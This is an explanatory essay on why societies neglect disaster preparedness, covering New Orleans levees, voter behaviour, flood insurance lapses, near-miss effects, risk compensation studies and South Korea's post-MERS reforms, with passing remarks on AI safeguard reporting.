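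A 1 percent yearly chance of a surge above the standard adds up to a 26 percent chance of at least one over a 30-year mortgage. The higher level would have cut that to 14 percent. A surge above the standard would not necessarily break the walls, because engineers have put concrete on the ground behind some of them to keep overflowing water from washing away the soil. Brookings' *Twenty Years after Hurricane Katrina and the failures of the federal levees* finds that the region is almost certainly better able to prevent and manage flooding than before.

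But the new levees are sinking while the sea rises. The original laws did not provide money to raise them, and voters rarely reward officials for preventing a flood. Engineers designed the system to provide adequate protection until 2057. The Corps estimates the necessary upgrades will cost about $1.1 billion. In April 2025 it agreed with one of the local flood authorities to spend $4.6 million designing improvements. A second agreement, in May 2026, covers levees protecting about 257,000 people on the west bank of the Mississippi. It is meant to maintain the current standard until 2073, but the first construction contract is not due until 2029, according to Louisiana's coastal authority (CPRA, 2026).

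Flood insurance gives officials a strong reason to maintain the levees. If protection falls below the 1 percent standard, hundreds of thousands of property owners could lose access to federal cover, which 74 percent of homes in neighbouring Jefferson Parish have. Auditors and Visa put similar pressure on companies to prepare for the Y2K bug. But insurance gives officials much less reason to exceed the standard. In autumn 2026 they were planning a three-year, $3 million study of a higher level of protection for the east bank, with no guarantee of money to build it (Asteur en Louisiane's *La Nouvelle-Orléans étudie le renforcement de ses digues face aux risques climatiques* (2026)).

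Work outside the levees is also uncertain. A narrow strip of marsh east of the city helps protect the levees from storm surge, but it is disappearing. A $101 million project to restore part of it could begin in 2027 (Baurick, 2026, *A shrinking strip of New Orleans marsh helps protect 1.5 million people*). The state has started and stopped this effort before.

Some people who know the levee system well think New Orleans has become too confident again. John Barry, who served on one of its levee boards until 2013, complained of "complacency in the city" in International Business Times' *Tempting Fate*. Colten (2025), a geographer who worked on the 2006 study with Kates, argues that rebuilding efforts often put economic growth ahead of safety.

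In a 2026 study, researchers urged Louisiana to start planning for people to move away from the coast over several generations. Mayor Helena Moreno replied that the researchers underestimated human innovation, and asked why they had singled out New Orleans and not Miami or New York (Axios). Her question is fair, but planning for a gradual move would not require anyone to leave now, and it could guide where the city allows new houses.

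## Voters and householders after floods and storms

New Orleans is only one city, and it is famous because its levees failed, so a fairer test of neglect would also include places that escaped disaster. Researchers have run such tests using American county election results and flood insurance records.

### Votes for relief but not for preparedness

Healy and Malhotra (2009), in *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, asked whether voters reward a president's party for spending before a disaster or after it. They matched federal spending and disaster damage with results from nearly all 3,141 US counties in the five presidential elections from 1988 to 2004. Relief was mostly direct payments, such as compensation to farmers for lost crops. Preparedness included flood control works, emergency training and hurricane planning.

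They compared each county with itself over time, allowing for national swings and the county's past votes. Where relief rose from $1 to $10 per person, the president's party gained about 0.77 percentage points. At the average rate, one extra vote cost about $27,000 in relief. Preparedness spending won no detectable votes. That estimate is imprecise, so voters may have rewarded preparedness slightly, but even the top of its margin of error was less than a sixth of the estimate for relief.

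Healy and Malhotra also estimated how much damage preparedness prevented. Over two election cycles, 1 percent more preparedness spending cost $6.7 million and reduced damage in the next cycle by about $49 million, or roughly $7 for every dollar. Adding the benefits in later years, discounted for interest and wear, brought the total to about $15 per dollar. These figures are rough. The margin of error for the first cycle runs from about $1.60 to $13, though even the low end is more than the dollar spent. An additional dollar would probably prevent less damage than the average one, since governments tend to do the most urgent projects first.

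The federal government nevertheless spent an average of $3.05 billion a year on disaster relief and only $195 million on preparedness. Before the 1988 election, it spent 28 cents on preparedness for every dollar of relief. By 2004 this had fallen to 1 cent, or 5 cents including firefighting grants that were mostly a response to terrorism. Growing relief payments explain much of this fall, but preparedness spending excluding those grants also fell, from $1.41 to $0.53 per person.

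Healy and Malhotra found that voters rewarded disaster relief only when it went directly to individuals. Preparedness spending won no votes, but neither did shared relief, such as clearing debris. Healy and Malhotra called voters myopic, but only 0.4 percent of preparedness money went to individuals, so the data can't show whether voters undervalue preparedness or simply like receiving cheques.

### What voters could reasonably know

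*Learning about Voter Rationality* (Ashworth, Bueno de Mesquita and Friedenberg, 2018) showed that sensible voters might punish politicians for bad weather. A mayor doesn't cause a hurricane, but voters can learn from it whether the mayor prepared for one. Some political scientists have taken such punishment as a sign that voters are irrational.

Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that voters think a typical mayor has a 60 percent chance of being competent and a typical challenger 50 percent. If there is no hurricane, voters learn nothing new and re-elect every mayor. After a hurricane, they can see how well each city prepared, so they keep the competent 60 percent and replace the rest. Mayors therefore lose more elections after hurricanes, even though voters don't blame them for the hurricane itself.

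Voters may have little basis for rewarding preparedness until a storm tests it. Healy and Malhotra checked whether earlier preparedness spending won more votes in counties that later suffered more damage, and found no sign that it did. But in two of the four elections they could use, the other party had held the presidency when the government spent the money, so voters had no reason to thank the party in power.

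*Preventing Prevention* (Gailmard and Patty, 2019) presents a mathematical model in which voters do not know politicians' motives. In the model, fully rational voters know that the government spends too little on prevention, yet they usually re-elect it and would punish a politician who spent more. Mistrust could explain this, because a voter who sees an expensive new flood wall may not be able to tell whether the mayor wanted to protect the city or reward a contractor. Research by the political scientist Talbot Andrews and colleagues fits this explanation. They found that trust falls when voters know a leader can profit personally from a policy (UConn Today's *When it Comes to Disaster Prevention Policies, Who Can We Trust?*).

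These models show that the voting pattern doesn't prove voters are foolish, but they aren't evidence that voters actually reason this way. A politician who wants to win has the same weak incentive to prepare whether voters are short-sighted or just suspicious.

### Surveys and referendums

When researchers ask people directly, most say they want prevention. *The Politics of Disaster Prevention* (Gilens, Mendelberg and Short, 2024) surveyed 2,932 American adults in 2021. Of these, 69 percent said the government should put prevention first, and 20 percent said relief. Majorities of Republicans and of people with little trust in government also chose prevention. A second survey in 2023, when COVID-19 was less prominent, again found a strong preference for prevention, although support for spending more on it had fallen by 6.6 points.

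They also asked people to judge imaginary governors seeking re-election. Some had raised taxes and cut other programmes to pay for prevention or relief, and others had declined to. Spending more on prevention helped a governor 3.3 times as much as spending more on relief. Prevention spending raised the share of people who would "definitely" vote for the governor by 9.9 percentage points, compared with 1.5 for relief spending.

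People often give survey answers that make them look sensible, and it is easy to say that prevention is better than cure. Gilens and colleagues tried to check for this by asking people, before the survey had mentioned prevention, what came to mind about disaster spending. Thirty percent brought up prevention, nearly as many as brought up relief. The researchers also found 11 state referendums on disaster prevention that legislatures had put to voters between 1990 and 2022. Voters approved 82 percent of them, compared with 75 percent of legislative referendums in general. With so few cases, the difference is about one referendum, but the high approval rate is hard to reconcile with the idea that voters don't care about prevention.

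In one of these referendums, held in California in 2006, 64 percent of voters approved $4.1 billion in bonds for flood control. Experts had called the state's levees a "ticking time bomb" in January 2005, but large-scale action came only after Hurricane Katrina that August. Supporters of the bonds mentioned Katrina in their ballot argument. Most voters in Los Angeles County voted yes, even though most of the work would be done elsewhere.

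The surveys and the election results probably differ because voters have different information in each. People read about prevention spending in a survey or on a ballot paper, but in an ordinary election few voters know whether their county received a flood control grant. Gilens and colleagues favour this explanation, and limit their claim about candidates to cases where prevention and relief are equally visible.

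Project Impact offers a small test, outside surveys, of whether voters reward preparedness. In the late 1990s, FEMA gave 57 communities $500,000 or $1 million each to prepare for disasters, and involved local businesses and residents in the work. Between 1996 and 2000, the vote shifted 1.9 percentage points more towards the Democrats, who held the presidency, in counties with a funded community than elsewhere. Healy and Malhotra call this only suggestive, because the chosen communities may have differed in other ways. The Bush administration cancelled the programme in February 2001, on the day an earthquake struck the Seattle area, where people credited Project Impact with limiting the damage.

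Politicians may also misjudge voters. For *Legislators do not harness voter support for disaster preparedness*, Anderson, DeLeo and Taylor (2022) surveyed the public and state legislators. They found that the public was equally interested in preparedness and relief, but legislators typically thought people cared more about relief. A legislator who believes this has little reason to publicise a flood wall, so voters may never hear about it.

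### Flood insurance

Insurance records show what people do when the decision is their own. Ordinary American home insurance does not cover floods, so homeowners who want help paying to rebuild after one have to buy a separate policy, usually from a federal programme, and renew it every year.

*Learning about an Infrequent Event* (Gallagher, 2013) compared flood insurance purchases before and after large floods between 1990 and 2007, in counties with 93 percent of the US population. In flooded communities, the number of policies per person rose by 8 percent in the year of the flood and peaked a year later at a modest 9 percent above its old level. It then declined, and after nine years the difference was no longer statistically detectable.

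The floods gave people very little new information. Most communities had decades of flood records and public maps of the areas at risk. The government set prices nationally, so a flooded home didn't become more expensive to insure. If homeowners had been using the whole record, one more flood would barely have changed their estimate of the danger. They also responded about as strongly to less costly floods as to expensive ones, and the same rise and fall followed a second flood.

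Insurance take-up may fall back after a flood because residents forget the flood, or because people who moved in later never heard about it. Gallagher could not follow individual households, and the evidence on newcomers' role is mixed. Take-up fell faster in growing communities, which have more newcomers, but communities with high migration did not differ reliably from the rest. The cause may matter little for planning, since fewer residents remember the flood either way.

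Dropping the insurance was less clearly a mistake. Most homeowners paid premiums 30 to 40 percent higher than their expected damage, so some may have overreacted to the flood by buying a policy and corrected themselves by dropping it a few years later. But neither the risk nor the price changed much in between, so unless a family's finances had changed, it is hard to see how both decisions could be right.

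In *Policy Tenure Under the U.S. National Flood Insurance Program*, Michel-Kerjan, Lemoyne de Forges and Kunreuther (2012) tracked individual policies from 2001 to 2009 and found that half of new policies lapsed within two to four years.

| Year bought | New policies | Still in force after 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years | After 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2001 | 841,000 | 73% | 49% | 39% | 29% |
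| 2004 | 986,000 | 78% | 65% | 55% | 38% |
| 2006 | 1,299,000 | 73% | 59% | 48% | not yet known |

The 2006 row includes the rush after Katrina, when the total number of policies grew by 14 percent instead of the usual 0 to 4 percent. These buyers kept their policies no longer than people who bought in 2004, and apparently dropped them sooner.

A flood insurance policy ends when the owner moves house, but moving explains only some of the lapses. About 16 percent of Americans had moved in the previous year, while 27 percent of policies taken out in 2001 lapsed within a year. People typically stayed in one home for five or six years, longer than they kept their insurance. Policies lapsed about as fast in high-risk areas as elsewhere, even though many owners there had mortgages that required flood insurance. Banks check for insurance when they issue a loan, but may not check that the owner renews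 it.

These lapses show how few households treat flood insurance as a permanent expense, even though the total number of policies grew because new buyers more than replaced the people who left. Michel-Kerjan and colleagues suggest policies that last several years and stay with the property when it is sold. A homeowner would have to decide only once, perhaps while they still remembered the last flood vividly. California's bonds worked similarly for public money, because a single vote soon after Katrina paid for years of work on levees.

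### Near misses

Many people who live near a coast or river have escaped disaster only by chance, for example when a hurricane turned away at the last moment. Such a near miss ought to serve as a warning that came without the damage.

In *Why Near-Miss Events Can Decrease an Individual's Protective Response to Hurricanes*, Dillon, Tinsley and Cronin (2011) found in experiments that people who knew of an earlier near miss tended to think the danger was lower and take fewer precautions. According to Newswise's *Disaster Near Misses Can Produce Sense of Security*, this was true of professional risk experts as well as the general public.

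People seem to treat a house's survival as evidence that it is strong, even when the storm simply missed it. Feeling safer would make sense if the house had survived because it was well built, but a miss is almost no evidence of how the house will fare in the next storm.

A near miss can make people more or less cautious, depending on how it is described. Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin (2012) found in *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making* that people who saw a near miss as a disaster that did not occur took more risks afterwards, while seeing it as a disaster that almost happened encouraged people to take precautions. Much of this research uses imaginary situations, so the effect could be smaller when someone is deciding whether to leave a real house. But Louisiana's officials treated Hurricane Georges as a disaster that almost happened, which led to the Hurricane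 Pam exercise.

Anyone reporting a harm that people avoided should say how close it came, what stopped it and what would have happened otherwise. Residents who hear only that a levee held will feel reassured, but learning that the water came within 20 centimetres of the top gives them a reason to raise it. AI developers should include the same details when they publish attempts at misuse that their safeguards blocked, since a bare count could leave readers feeling safe.

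Reports of a flood can influence people it did not harm. Gallagher found that when a flood struck one part of a television market, insurance purchases also rose in the parts that stayed dry, by about a third as much as in the flooded communities. Local stations ran about three times as many flood stories in years with a major flood as in other years. The increase in the dry communities lasted about six years, so even a well-written report would need repeating.

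## Whether protection makes people careless, from seat belts to climate policy

Households lose interest in flood insurance within a few years, even without new protection. Protection could speed this up by giving people a reason to relax, and opponents of safety measures have long argued that it does. They often confuse risk compensation, where people who feel safer take more risks, with crowding out, where one measure reduces support for another.

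People may respond to protection by taking more risks or by seeing less need for further measures, and neither response implies the other. A driver who speeds because he is wearing a seat belt may still want strict road safety laws, and a voter who sees less need for a carbon tax after insulating the attic is not taking any new risk.

### Peltzman and the car safety rules

In the mid to late 1960s, the US government began requiring safety features in new cars. Econlib lists seat belts for every occupant, energy-absorbing steering columns, stronger windshields, dual brakes and padded instrument panels. Engineering studies implied that road deaths would have been 20 percent higher without such devices. But in 1975 the Chicago economist Sam Peltzman argued that the rules had saved no lives overall. The Fraser Institute's *Regulation* (2023) quotes his most confident conclusion, that "auto safety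 regulation has not affected the highway death rate".

Peltzman reasoned that drivers trade safety against other things they want, such as arriving sooner. A seat belt and a padded dashboard make a crash less dangerous to the driver, so some drivers will drive faster. The result is more crashes, each less deadly to the people in the car. Pedestrians face more crashes without any added protection. This reasoning seemed to fit Peltzman's figures, in which the rules had saved some people in cars, but more pedestrians had died and there had been more non-fatal accidents.

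Peltzman had not set out to show this. In Peltzman and Strong's 2016 interview, *Sam Peltzman Thinks You Should Belt Up*, he recalled asking a research assistant to estimate how much the rules had helped, but the assistant could not find any benefit.

*Automobile Safety Regulations and Death Reductions in the United States* (1981) used data on 236,000 vehicles in crashes and linked the federal safety standards to some 37,000 fewer deaths. Cars that met the standards were also in fewer fatal collisions with pedestrians, the opposite of what Peltzman's theory predicts. *Automobile safety regulation and offsetting behaviour* (Crandall and Graham, 1984) found some riskier driving, but the engineering benefits appeared to "swamp" it. *A Note On Peltzman's Theory Of Offsetting Consumer Behavior* (Garbacz, 1985) re-estimated Peltzman's model with richer data and found little or no sign of riskier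 driving.

Peltzman now calls his study "a primitive piece of work" and says he would ask an undergraduate who handed it in to redo it. He has never advised anyone against wearing a seat belt, but he still defends the basic theory and says the debate is about how large the response is in particular cases.

### Seat-belt laws

Laws requiring seat belt use allow a better test because American states passed them at different times. New York's came first, in December 1984, and by the end of 1997 every state but New Hampshire had one. Cohen and Einav (2003), in *The Effects of Mandatory Seat Belt Laws on Driving Behavior*, compared belt use and road deaths across all states from 1983 to 1997.

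People are more likely to buckle up where driving is dangerous, so in the raw data more belt use went with more deaths, even among people in cars. To avoid this bias, Cohen and Einav compared each state with itself over time, looking at the changes in belt use that followed a new law. Laws that let police stop a driver just for not wearing a belt raised belt use by about 22 percentage points. Weaker laws, which let police fine only drivers they had stopped for something else, raised it by about 11.

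Each extra percentage point of belt use nationally saved about 136 lives a year. Cohen and Einav found no statistically significant effect on deaths among pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists. Belts cannot protect these people directly, so a rise in their deaths would have suggested worse driving. They also found no significant change in the number of accidents in the 17 states where they could check.

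A real effect can fail to reach statistical significance, so the size of the estimate matters too. In one of Cohen and Einav's two main models, the estimated rise in deaths outside cars equaled about 13 percent of the fall in deaths inside them. At the top of the margin of error, it would equal about 40 percent. In the other model, deaths outside cars fell slightly. The data are therefore consistent with some risk compensation, but not enough to cancel the benefit.

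A simplified example shows how much worse people would have to drive to cancel the benefit of seat belts. Suppose that nobody wears a belt, and that 35,000 people in cars and 5,000 people outside them die in crashes each year, roughly the American totals at the time. Laboratory evidence suggests that belts prevent 40 to 50 percent of deaths among front-seat passengers in a crash, so the example assumes 45 percent for everyone in the car. Then everyone starts wearing a belt, and some drivers become careless.

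| Situation | Deaths in cars | Deaths outside cars | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No belts | 35,000 | 5,000 | 40,000 |
| Belts, same driving | 19,250 | 5,000 | 24,250 |
| Belts, 10% more crashes | 21,175 | 5,500 | 26,675 |
| Belts, 30% more crashes | 25,025 | 6,500 | 31,525 |
| Belts, 65% more crashes | about 31,750 | about 8,250 | about 40,000 |

With 10 percent more crashes, belts would still save, on balance, about 85 percent as many lives as they would if nobody drove differently. Crashes would have to rise by 65 percent to cancel the whole benefit, since 40,000 ÷ 24,250 is about 1.65. Researchers would easily notice that, because deaths outside cars would also rise by 65 percent. But even a 10 percent rise is unfair to the 500 extra people who die outside cars, because seat belts don't protect them.

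Cohen and Einav estimated that raising seat belt use from 68 to 90 percent would save 1,500 to 3,000 lives a year, well below the government's estimate of 5,536. Careless driving could explain some of the gap, but so could differences between people who obey belt laws and people who don't. Earlier research had found that cautious people were more likely to comply, and belts save fewer lives among people who seldom crash.

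In *Mandatory Seatbelt Laws and Traffic Fatalities*, Anderson, Liang and Sabia (2022) repeated the analysis, got nearly the same results, and then added data up to 2019. The stronger laws reduced deaths in cars by 5 to 9 percent, while estimates for the weaker laws depended on the method. Their main models showed no effect on people outside cars, but a few alternatives did. When they gave populous states more weight, three of four versions showed deaths outside cars rising after states upgraded a weak law to a strong one. These results are a reason not to rule out risk compensation. But the 5 to 9 percent reduction is based on actual deaths, so it already includes the harm that any riskier driving did to people in cars.

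Maheshri and Winston (2026), in *Methodological Shortcomings and Opportunities in Automobile Safety Research*, object that most work in the field cannot measure such responses. Police reports cover only trips that ended in a crash, and drivers in a simulator know they cannot get hurt. Maheshri and Winston accept that statewide totals avoid these problems, although researchers can answer fewer questions with them. The two studies of belt laws used statewide totals.

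### Helmets, vaccines, HIV drugs and masks

The same worry delayed some health measures. Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, WHO warned that wearing a medical mask unnecessarily could create "a false sense of security" and lead people to neglect hand washing. In *Is risk compensation threatening public health in the covid-19 pandemic?*, Mantzari, Rubin and Marteau (2020) checked this warning against reviews of other measures that people had said encouraged risk-taking.

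A review of bicycle helmets found "little to no support" for the idea that wearing one goes with riskier behaviour, and a review of skiers and snowboarders reached a similar conclusion. A review of 20 studies found no link between riskier sex and the vaccine against HPV, the virus behind most cervical cancer. Vaccinated people were less likely to have unprotected sex, perhaps partly because cautious people are more likely to get vaccinated.

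The most precise figures concern pre-exposure prophylaxis, or PrEP, a drug people take to avoid catching HIV. Someone who feels safe from HIV might stop using condoms and catch other infections. The review that Mantzari and colleagues cite compared infections among trial participants offered PrEP with infections among those given a placebo or nothing.

| Infection | Trials | Risk with PrEP compared with no PrEP | Margin of error |
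|---|---|---|---|
| Syphilis | 4 | 1.08 | 0.98 to 1.18 |
| Gonorrhoea | 5 | 1.07 | 0.82 to 1.39 |
| Chlamydia | 5 | 0.97 | 0.80 to 1.18 |
| Bacterial infections combined | 2 | 1.14 | 0.97 to 1.34 |

A figure of 1.08 means 8 percent more infections. None of these results differs significantly from 1, though the last is compatible with an increase of a third.

Placebo trials are a poor test of risk compensation. Volunteers do not know whether they are taking the real drug, so those who are have no more reason to feel safe than those taking the placebo. Mantzari and colleagues gave the trials more weight than an earlier review of observational studies, which had reported riskier behaviour. People in those studies knew they were protected, but people who expect to take risks may also be keener to get PrEP. How PrEP changes behaviour in ordinary use is therefore less certain than the table suggests.

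Mantzari and colleagues found six randomised trials of masks, covering 2,042 households, student residences and pilgrims' tents. Masks did not reduce hand washing in any of them. They called risk compensation a "dead horse" that needed burying, although none of the trials measured whether mask wearers kept their distance from others.

That was premature. *Effect of face-covering use on adherence to other COVID-19 protective behaviours* (Millest, Saeed and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 47 papers and found no consistent evidence for or against it. In 10 of 13 laboratory experiments, people kept less distance when someone else wore a mask. In five of six field experiments, they kept the same distance or more, including in *Face masks increase compliance with physical distancing recommendations during the COVID-19 pandemic* (Seres, Balleyer and colleagues, 2021). The field experiments deserve more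 weight because most people in them did not know they were in an experiment, while people in the laboratory mostly chose a distance on a screen, where they could not catch anything.

The best evidence for risk compensation comes from phone location data. *Risk compensation and face mask mandates during the COVID-19 pandemic* (Yan, Bayham and colleagues, 2021) used the different dates on which American states and counties ordered people to wear masks to estimate how the orders changed behavior. Under the orders, people spent 11 to 24 fewer minutes a day at home, about 1 to 2 percent of the day, and went to restaurants more. Of the ten comparable studies in Millest and colleagues' review, five also found that people went out more under mask rules, four found no change, and one found that people stayed home more.

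Going out more isn't necessarily careless. If masks make a train safer, a journey that was too risky before may become reasonable. Yan and colleagues could not tell whether the virus spread more or less on balance.

People sometimes take enough extra risk to cancel the benefit of protection completely. *Estimating the Offsetting Effects of Driver Behavior in Response to Safety Regulation* examines Formula One racing from 1963 to 1973, when cars became safer but drivers became more reckless. On average, the safety changes left the number of driver casualties the same. Racing drivers win by going faster, and they know their cars well enough to judge how much extra risk they can take. A builder behind a levee also benefits from using the protection, because it makes more land available. A cyclist has much less to gain from riding badly in a helmet. People probably offset protection most when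 they gain from taking extra risk and can easily see how well protected they are.

Overestimating risk compensation also does harm. Mantzari and colleagues considered belief in risk compensation a greater threat to public health than the behaviour itself, because it gave people a reason to delay useful measures. They were overconfident about masks, but they seem right about most safety devices. A government that refuses to require seat belts because some people will drive faster gives up a large benefit to avoid a much smaller harm.

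### Saving energy at home and supporting a carbon tax

Most experiments on crowding out concern climate change, because households can act on it themselves but governments can do far more. After the Fukushima nuclear accident in 2011, many people in Japan cut their electricity use. Werfel (2017), in *Household behaviour crowds out support for climate change policy*, ran survey experiments there with more than 14,000 participants. Those randomly chosen to first report what they had done to save energy were less likely than the rest to support a higher tax on carbon emissions, and the drop was larger among those who had done more. Werfel argues that listing their efforts made people feel that society was making enough progress.

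*Priming for individual energy efficiency action crowds out support* (2022) reports a similar effect in a New Zealand survey of 1,846 owners of small rural properties. Some owners first read about the importance of saving energy and reducing waste, which lowered their support for national climate policy in farming. According to Landcare Research, the reading was more likely to lower support for climate policy than for biodiversity policy, which suggests that people had not just become tired of environmental rules.

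Another set of experiments, which three behavioural scientists published in 2019, tested whether a cheap government policy could reduce support for an expensive one. The cheap policy was a nudge, which changes how a choice is presented but leaves every option open. Electricity companies would sign customers up for renewable power automatically, and anyone could opt out. The expensive policy was a carbon tax of $40 a ton. Participants imagined they were policymakers. Half could pass the tax or do nothing, and the other half could also pass the nudge, alone or with the tax.

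| Participants | Support for the tax, no nudge on offer | Support for the tax, nudge on offer |
|---|---|---|
| 201 people | 70% | 55% |
| 401 people, same design | 72% | 63% |
| 399 people, told more about the tax's costs | 46% | 38% |
| 402 people, told more about the tax's costs | 45% | 26% |
| 400 people, offered a pension nudge instead | 44% | 44% |

The pension result shows that people did not simply dislike passing two policies at once, because they dropped the carbon tax only when the nudge addressed the same problem. The order of the decisions also mattered. In an experiment with 1,208 people, 61 percent supported the carbon tax when they decided on it first, but only 43 percent did after deciding on the nudge. Support for expanding social security fell by a similar amount after people considered the pension nudge. Deciding on a tax first did not reduce support for either nudge.

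The effect did not always replicate cleanly. When the researchers repeated their first comparison with twice as many people, the drop shrank from 15 points to about 8 and narrowly missed statistical significance. The next drop was also about 8 points and not statistically significant. Pooling the climate experiments gave a clear but small to moderate overall effect.

A carbon tax would cut emissions much more than the nudge, but participants in the first experiment rated the two about equally effective. The researchers suspected wishful thinking, because people who don't want to pay a tax have a reason to overestimate a painless alternative. But mistaken beliefs were only part of the explanation, since even people who knew the tax would do more were less willing to pass it when the nudge was available.

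### Telling people how little a measure does

In their last experiment, the same researchers tried to remove the effect with honest information. They divided 757 people into four groups.

| What people saw | Support for the carbon tax | Support for the nudge |
|---|---|---|
| Tax first | 70% | 78% |
| Nudge first | 60% | 82% |
| Nudge first, with a note on its small effect | 72% | 79% |
| Nudge first, with a note that the tax could replace other taxes | 73% | 84% |

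The note about the nudge's small effect restored support for the tax without significantly reducing support for the nudge. An organisation promoting a modest measure can therefore admit its limits and still win approval for it. This is only one experiment, with fewer than 200 people in each group, and the initial drop in support for the tax, from 70 to 60 percent, again narrowly missed statistical significance. But the recovery from 60 to 72 percent was significant, and adding such a note takes almost no effort.

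Other research suggests that crowding out depends heavily on how people hear about the two measures. *Moderating spillover* found that thinking about one's own green behaviour rarely reduced support for climate policy and could increase it. Support dropped only when individuals, rather than industry, would bear the policy's costs. That fits Werfel's experiments, which asked about a tax, but it is evidence against a general rule that personal effort weakens support for government action. Raimi (2021), in *How to encourage pro-environmental behaviors without crowding out public support*, advises campaigners to present personal actions as steps towards limiting climate change. Someone who sees recycling as a first step is less likely to feel they have done enough.

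### Solar geoengineering

Solar geoengineering means cooling the planet by reflecting more sunlight into space, for example with tiny particles high in the atmosphere. It would not remove the greenhouse gases that cause the warming. Many researchers have worried that just hearing about it would make people less willing to cut emissions. They usually call this "moral hazard".

Experiments have mostly failed to find this. *Moral hazards and solar radiation management* tested it on a representative sample of 2,284 Americans. Some read about solar geoengineering, others about climate change in general or an unrelated topic. The researchers measured donations to climate charities, clicks on petition links, support for a carbon tax and plans to cut emissions. Reading about geoengineering had no significant effect. The donations are especially useful evidence because they cost participants money.

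A much larger experiment reached about 340,000 people on Facebook. Messages about solar geoengineering or removing carbon dioxide from the air mostly drew about as much interest in supporting an environmental charity as ordinary climate messages did. The exceptions involved extreme messengers and framings. In a laboratory game about preventing a shared climate disaster, groups that could use solar geoengineering invested more in cutting emissions on average.

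These results seem to conflict with those of the nudge experiments, but the methods differed. People in the nudge experiments chose between two policies, one of them painless, while in most of the geoengineering experiments researchers gave people information and then watched what they did. News that scientists are considering dimming the sun may also alarm people, whereas automatic enrolment in a green electricity plan makes it sound as if the problem is being solved. So a measure probably crowds out others when it looks cheap, safe and sufficient, and geoengineering rarely looks that way to people first hearing about it.

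Vested interests may be a bigger concern than the public. The Harvard Project on Climate Agreements' *Moral Hazard and Solar Geoengineering* argues that vested interests will use solar geoengineering as another excuse to cut emissions too little. An oil company has a reason to do this whether or not voters become complacent, so surveys of voters cannot settle whether the technology would delay emissions cuts. SRM360, which publishes information on solar geoengineering, treats it as an open question how much existing policies on adapting to climate change and removing carbon dioxide have delayed emissions cuts.

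### Drivers and governments

There is better evidence for crowding out than for the strong form of risk compensation, in which careless behaviour cancels the protection. Repeated tests of seat-belt laws contradict the strong form, and there is little evidence for it outside unusual settings such as motor racing. Partial risk compensation seems to happen sometimes, but the protection usually still has a net benefit. Several randomised experiments have found crowding out, which in some cases reduced support for the more effective policy by 15 points or more. However, it is far from universal, and nearly all the evidence for it comes from hypothetical choices in surveys.

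Crowding out also resembles a government's funding decisions much more closely than a driver's behaviour does. A driver adjusts speed from moment to moment, usually without thinking about it, whereas a finance ministry compares proposals, knows what each would cost, and can point to a cheaper measure as proof that it has acted. The same comparison applies to AI safeguards and the defences outside them. Unlike the survey participants, governments also have a reason to choose between measures, because money for one often comes out of the budget for another, as with drugs and masks in the US emergency stockpile, and this can happen even if nobody feels any safer.

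Crowding out may affect even officials with policy expertise. One of the nudge experiments used 641 graduates of a public policy school, more than half of whom had held jobs that influenced policy. Their support for the carbon tax was about 17 points lower when they decided on the nudge first. The researchers did not test whether telling these graduates about the nudge's small effect would restore their support for the tax. Officials may already know that a cheap measure does little and choose it because it is cheap, in which case better information about its effect would not change their decision.

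## Warnings that were used in South Korea, Taiwan and Bangladesh

Officials often choose the cheap measure, but some governments have paid for expensive defences and maintained them for years. South Korea, Taiwan and Bangladesh each prepared after a disaster and did much better when the next one came. These cases were chosen because they were successes, so they show that countries can use their warnings, but not how often they do.

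### South Korea after MERS

In May 2015 a businessman fell ill after returning to South Korea from Bahrain. He went to three hospitals, and nobody there suspected MERS. The virus spread mainly inside hospitals, infecting 186 people and killing 38, according to *The Evolution of Vigilance and Its Atrophy Preceding the COVID-19 Global Pandemic* (Witek and Schwartz, 2022). *Biodefense and emergency use authorization* attributes 153 of the infections to five patients. Diagnosing one person late could therefore lead to dozens more cases.

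Tests were slow to reach hospitals because regulators had no fast way to approve commercial kits. Investigators also had trouble finding the people patients had met. *Strengthening epidemiologic investigation of infectious diseases in Korea* explains that no rules let investigators use personal data without conflicting with privacy law. They missed some contacts, some of whom later became ill.

Parliament set up a special committee, which held nine hearings, and the government drew up a list of 48 reforms. The main ones dealt directly with what had gone wrong:

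- **Emergency approval of tests.** Regulators could now authorise a new kit in one to two weeks instead of several months, according to *Experiences and Lessons Learned from COVID-19 Pandemic Management in South Korea*. They first used this power in August 2016, for MERS and Zika kits.
- **Contact tracing.** Investigators gained legal access to phone locations, bank card records and security camera footage. Health authorities had to publish where patients had been, because during MERS people had not known which hospitals to avoid.
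- **A stronger disease agency.** The Korea Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (KCDC) gained more authority, more investigators and an emergency centre that was open day and night.

South Korea also sustained its funding. Its budget for infectious diseases rose from $58 million to $135 million in 2016, and by 2020 it had grown 182 percent over five years, according to Lee (2020), in *Steering the Private Sector in COVID-19 Diagnostic Test Kit Development*. American funding for bird flu, by contrast, had collapsed a year after its peak.

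On 17 December 2019, two weeks before China announced the outbreak in Wuhan, KCDC's laboratory team rehearsed its response to an unknown coronavirus. The official who led the drill told Reuters that the match was "blind luck" (Taipei Times, 2020). The timing was lucky, but the team had chosen a coronavirus because of its experience with MERS. The team also realised from the drill that it needed a test for coronaviruses in general, including unknown ones.

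That test found South Korea's first case. On 19 January 2020 the agency used it on a woman from Wuhan who had arrived at Incheon airport with a fever, and genetic sequencing confirmed the new virus the next day. All 18 regional public laboratories were running the test by 24 January, according to *Early Laboratory Preparedness of the Korea Disease Control and Prevention Agency*, by Kim, Kang and colleagues. They worked for the agency and their paper praises it, but the dates are easy to check.

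KCDC called in about 20 biotech companies and promised them fast approval. Regulators authorised the first commercial test kit on 4 February and a second on 12 February, shortly before a large outbreak in the city of Daegu. By 25 February, South Korea had tested more than 35,000 people, while the United States had tested 425. By 9 March, 118 South Korean institutions could together run about 20,000 tests a day.

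New cases in South Korea peaked at 851 on 3 March, then stayed below 100 a day from mid-March to mid-August, according to Dyer (2021). The country managed this without a long lockdown.

The United States had been able to authorise unapproved medical products in an emergency since 2004, so the legal power alone does not explain the difference. *Biodefense and emergency use authorization* argues that the American system grew out of the 2001 anthrax attacks and was designed to distribute drugs, while South Korea's was designed for mass testing. This probably explains part of the difference, but the CDC's first test was also faulty, which has little to do with the purpose of the law.

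South Korea's preparations had gaps. *COVID-19 in South Korea* notes that the government had not built the specialised infectious disease hospitals it needed, and that KCDC was still part of the health ministry. The tracing system also took away a good deal of people's privacy. In a survey in early March 2020, 78 percent agreed that the government should relax human rights protections to contain the virus, but KCDC still cut back the details it published about patients that month.

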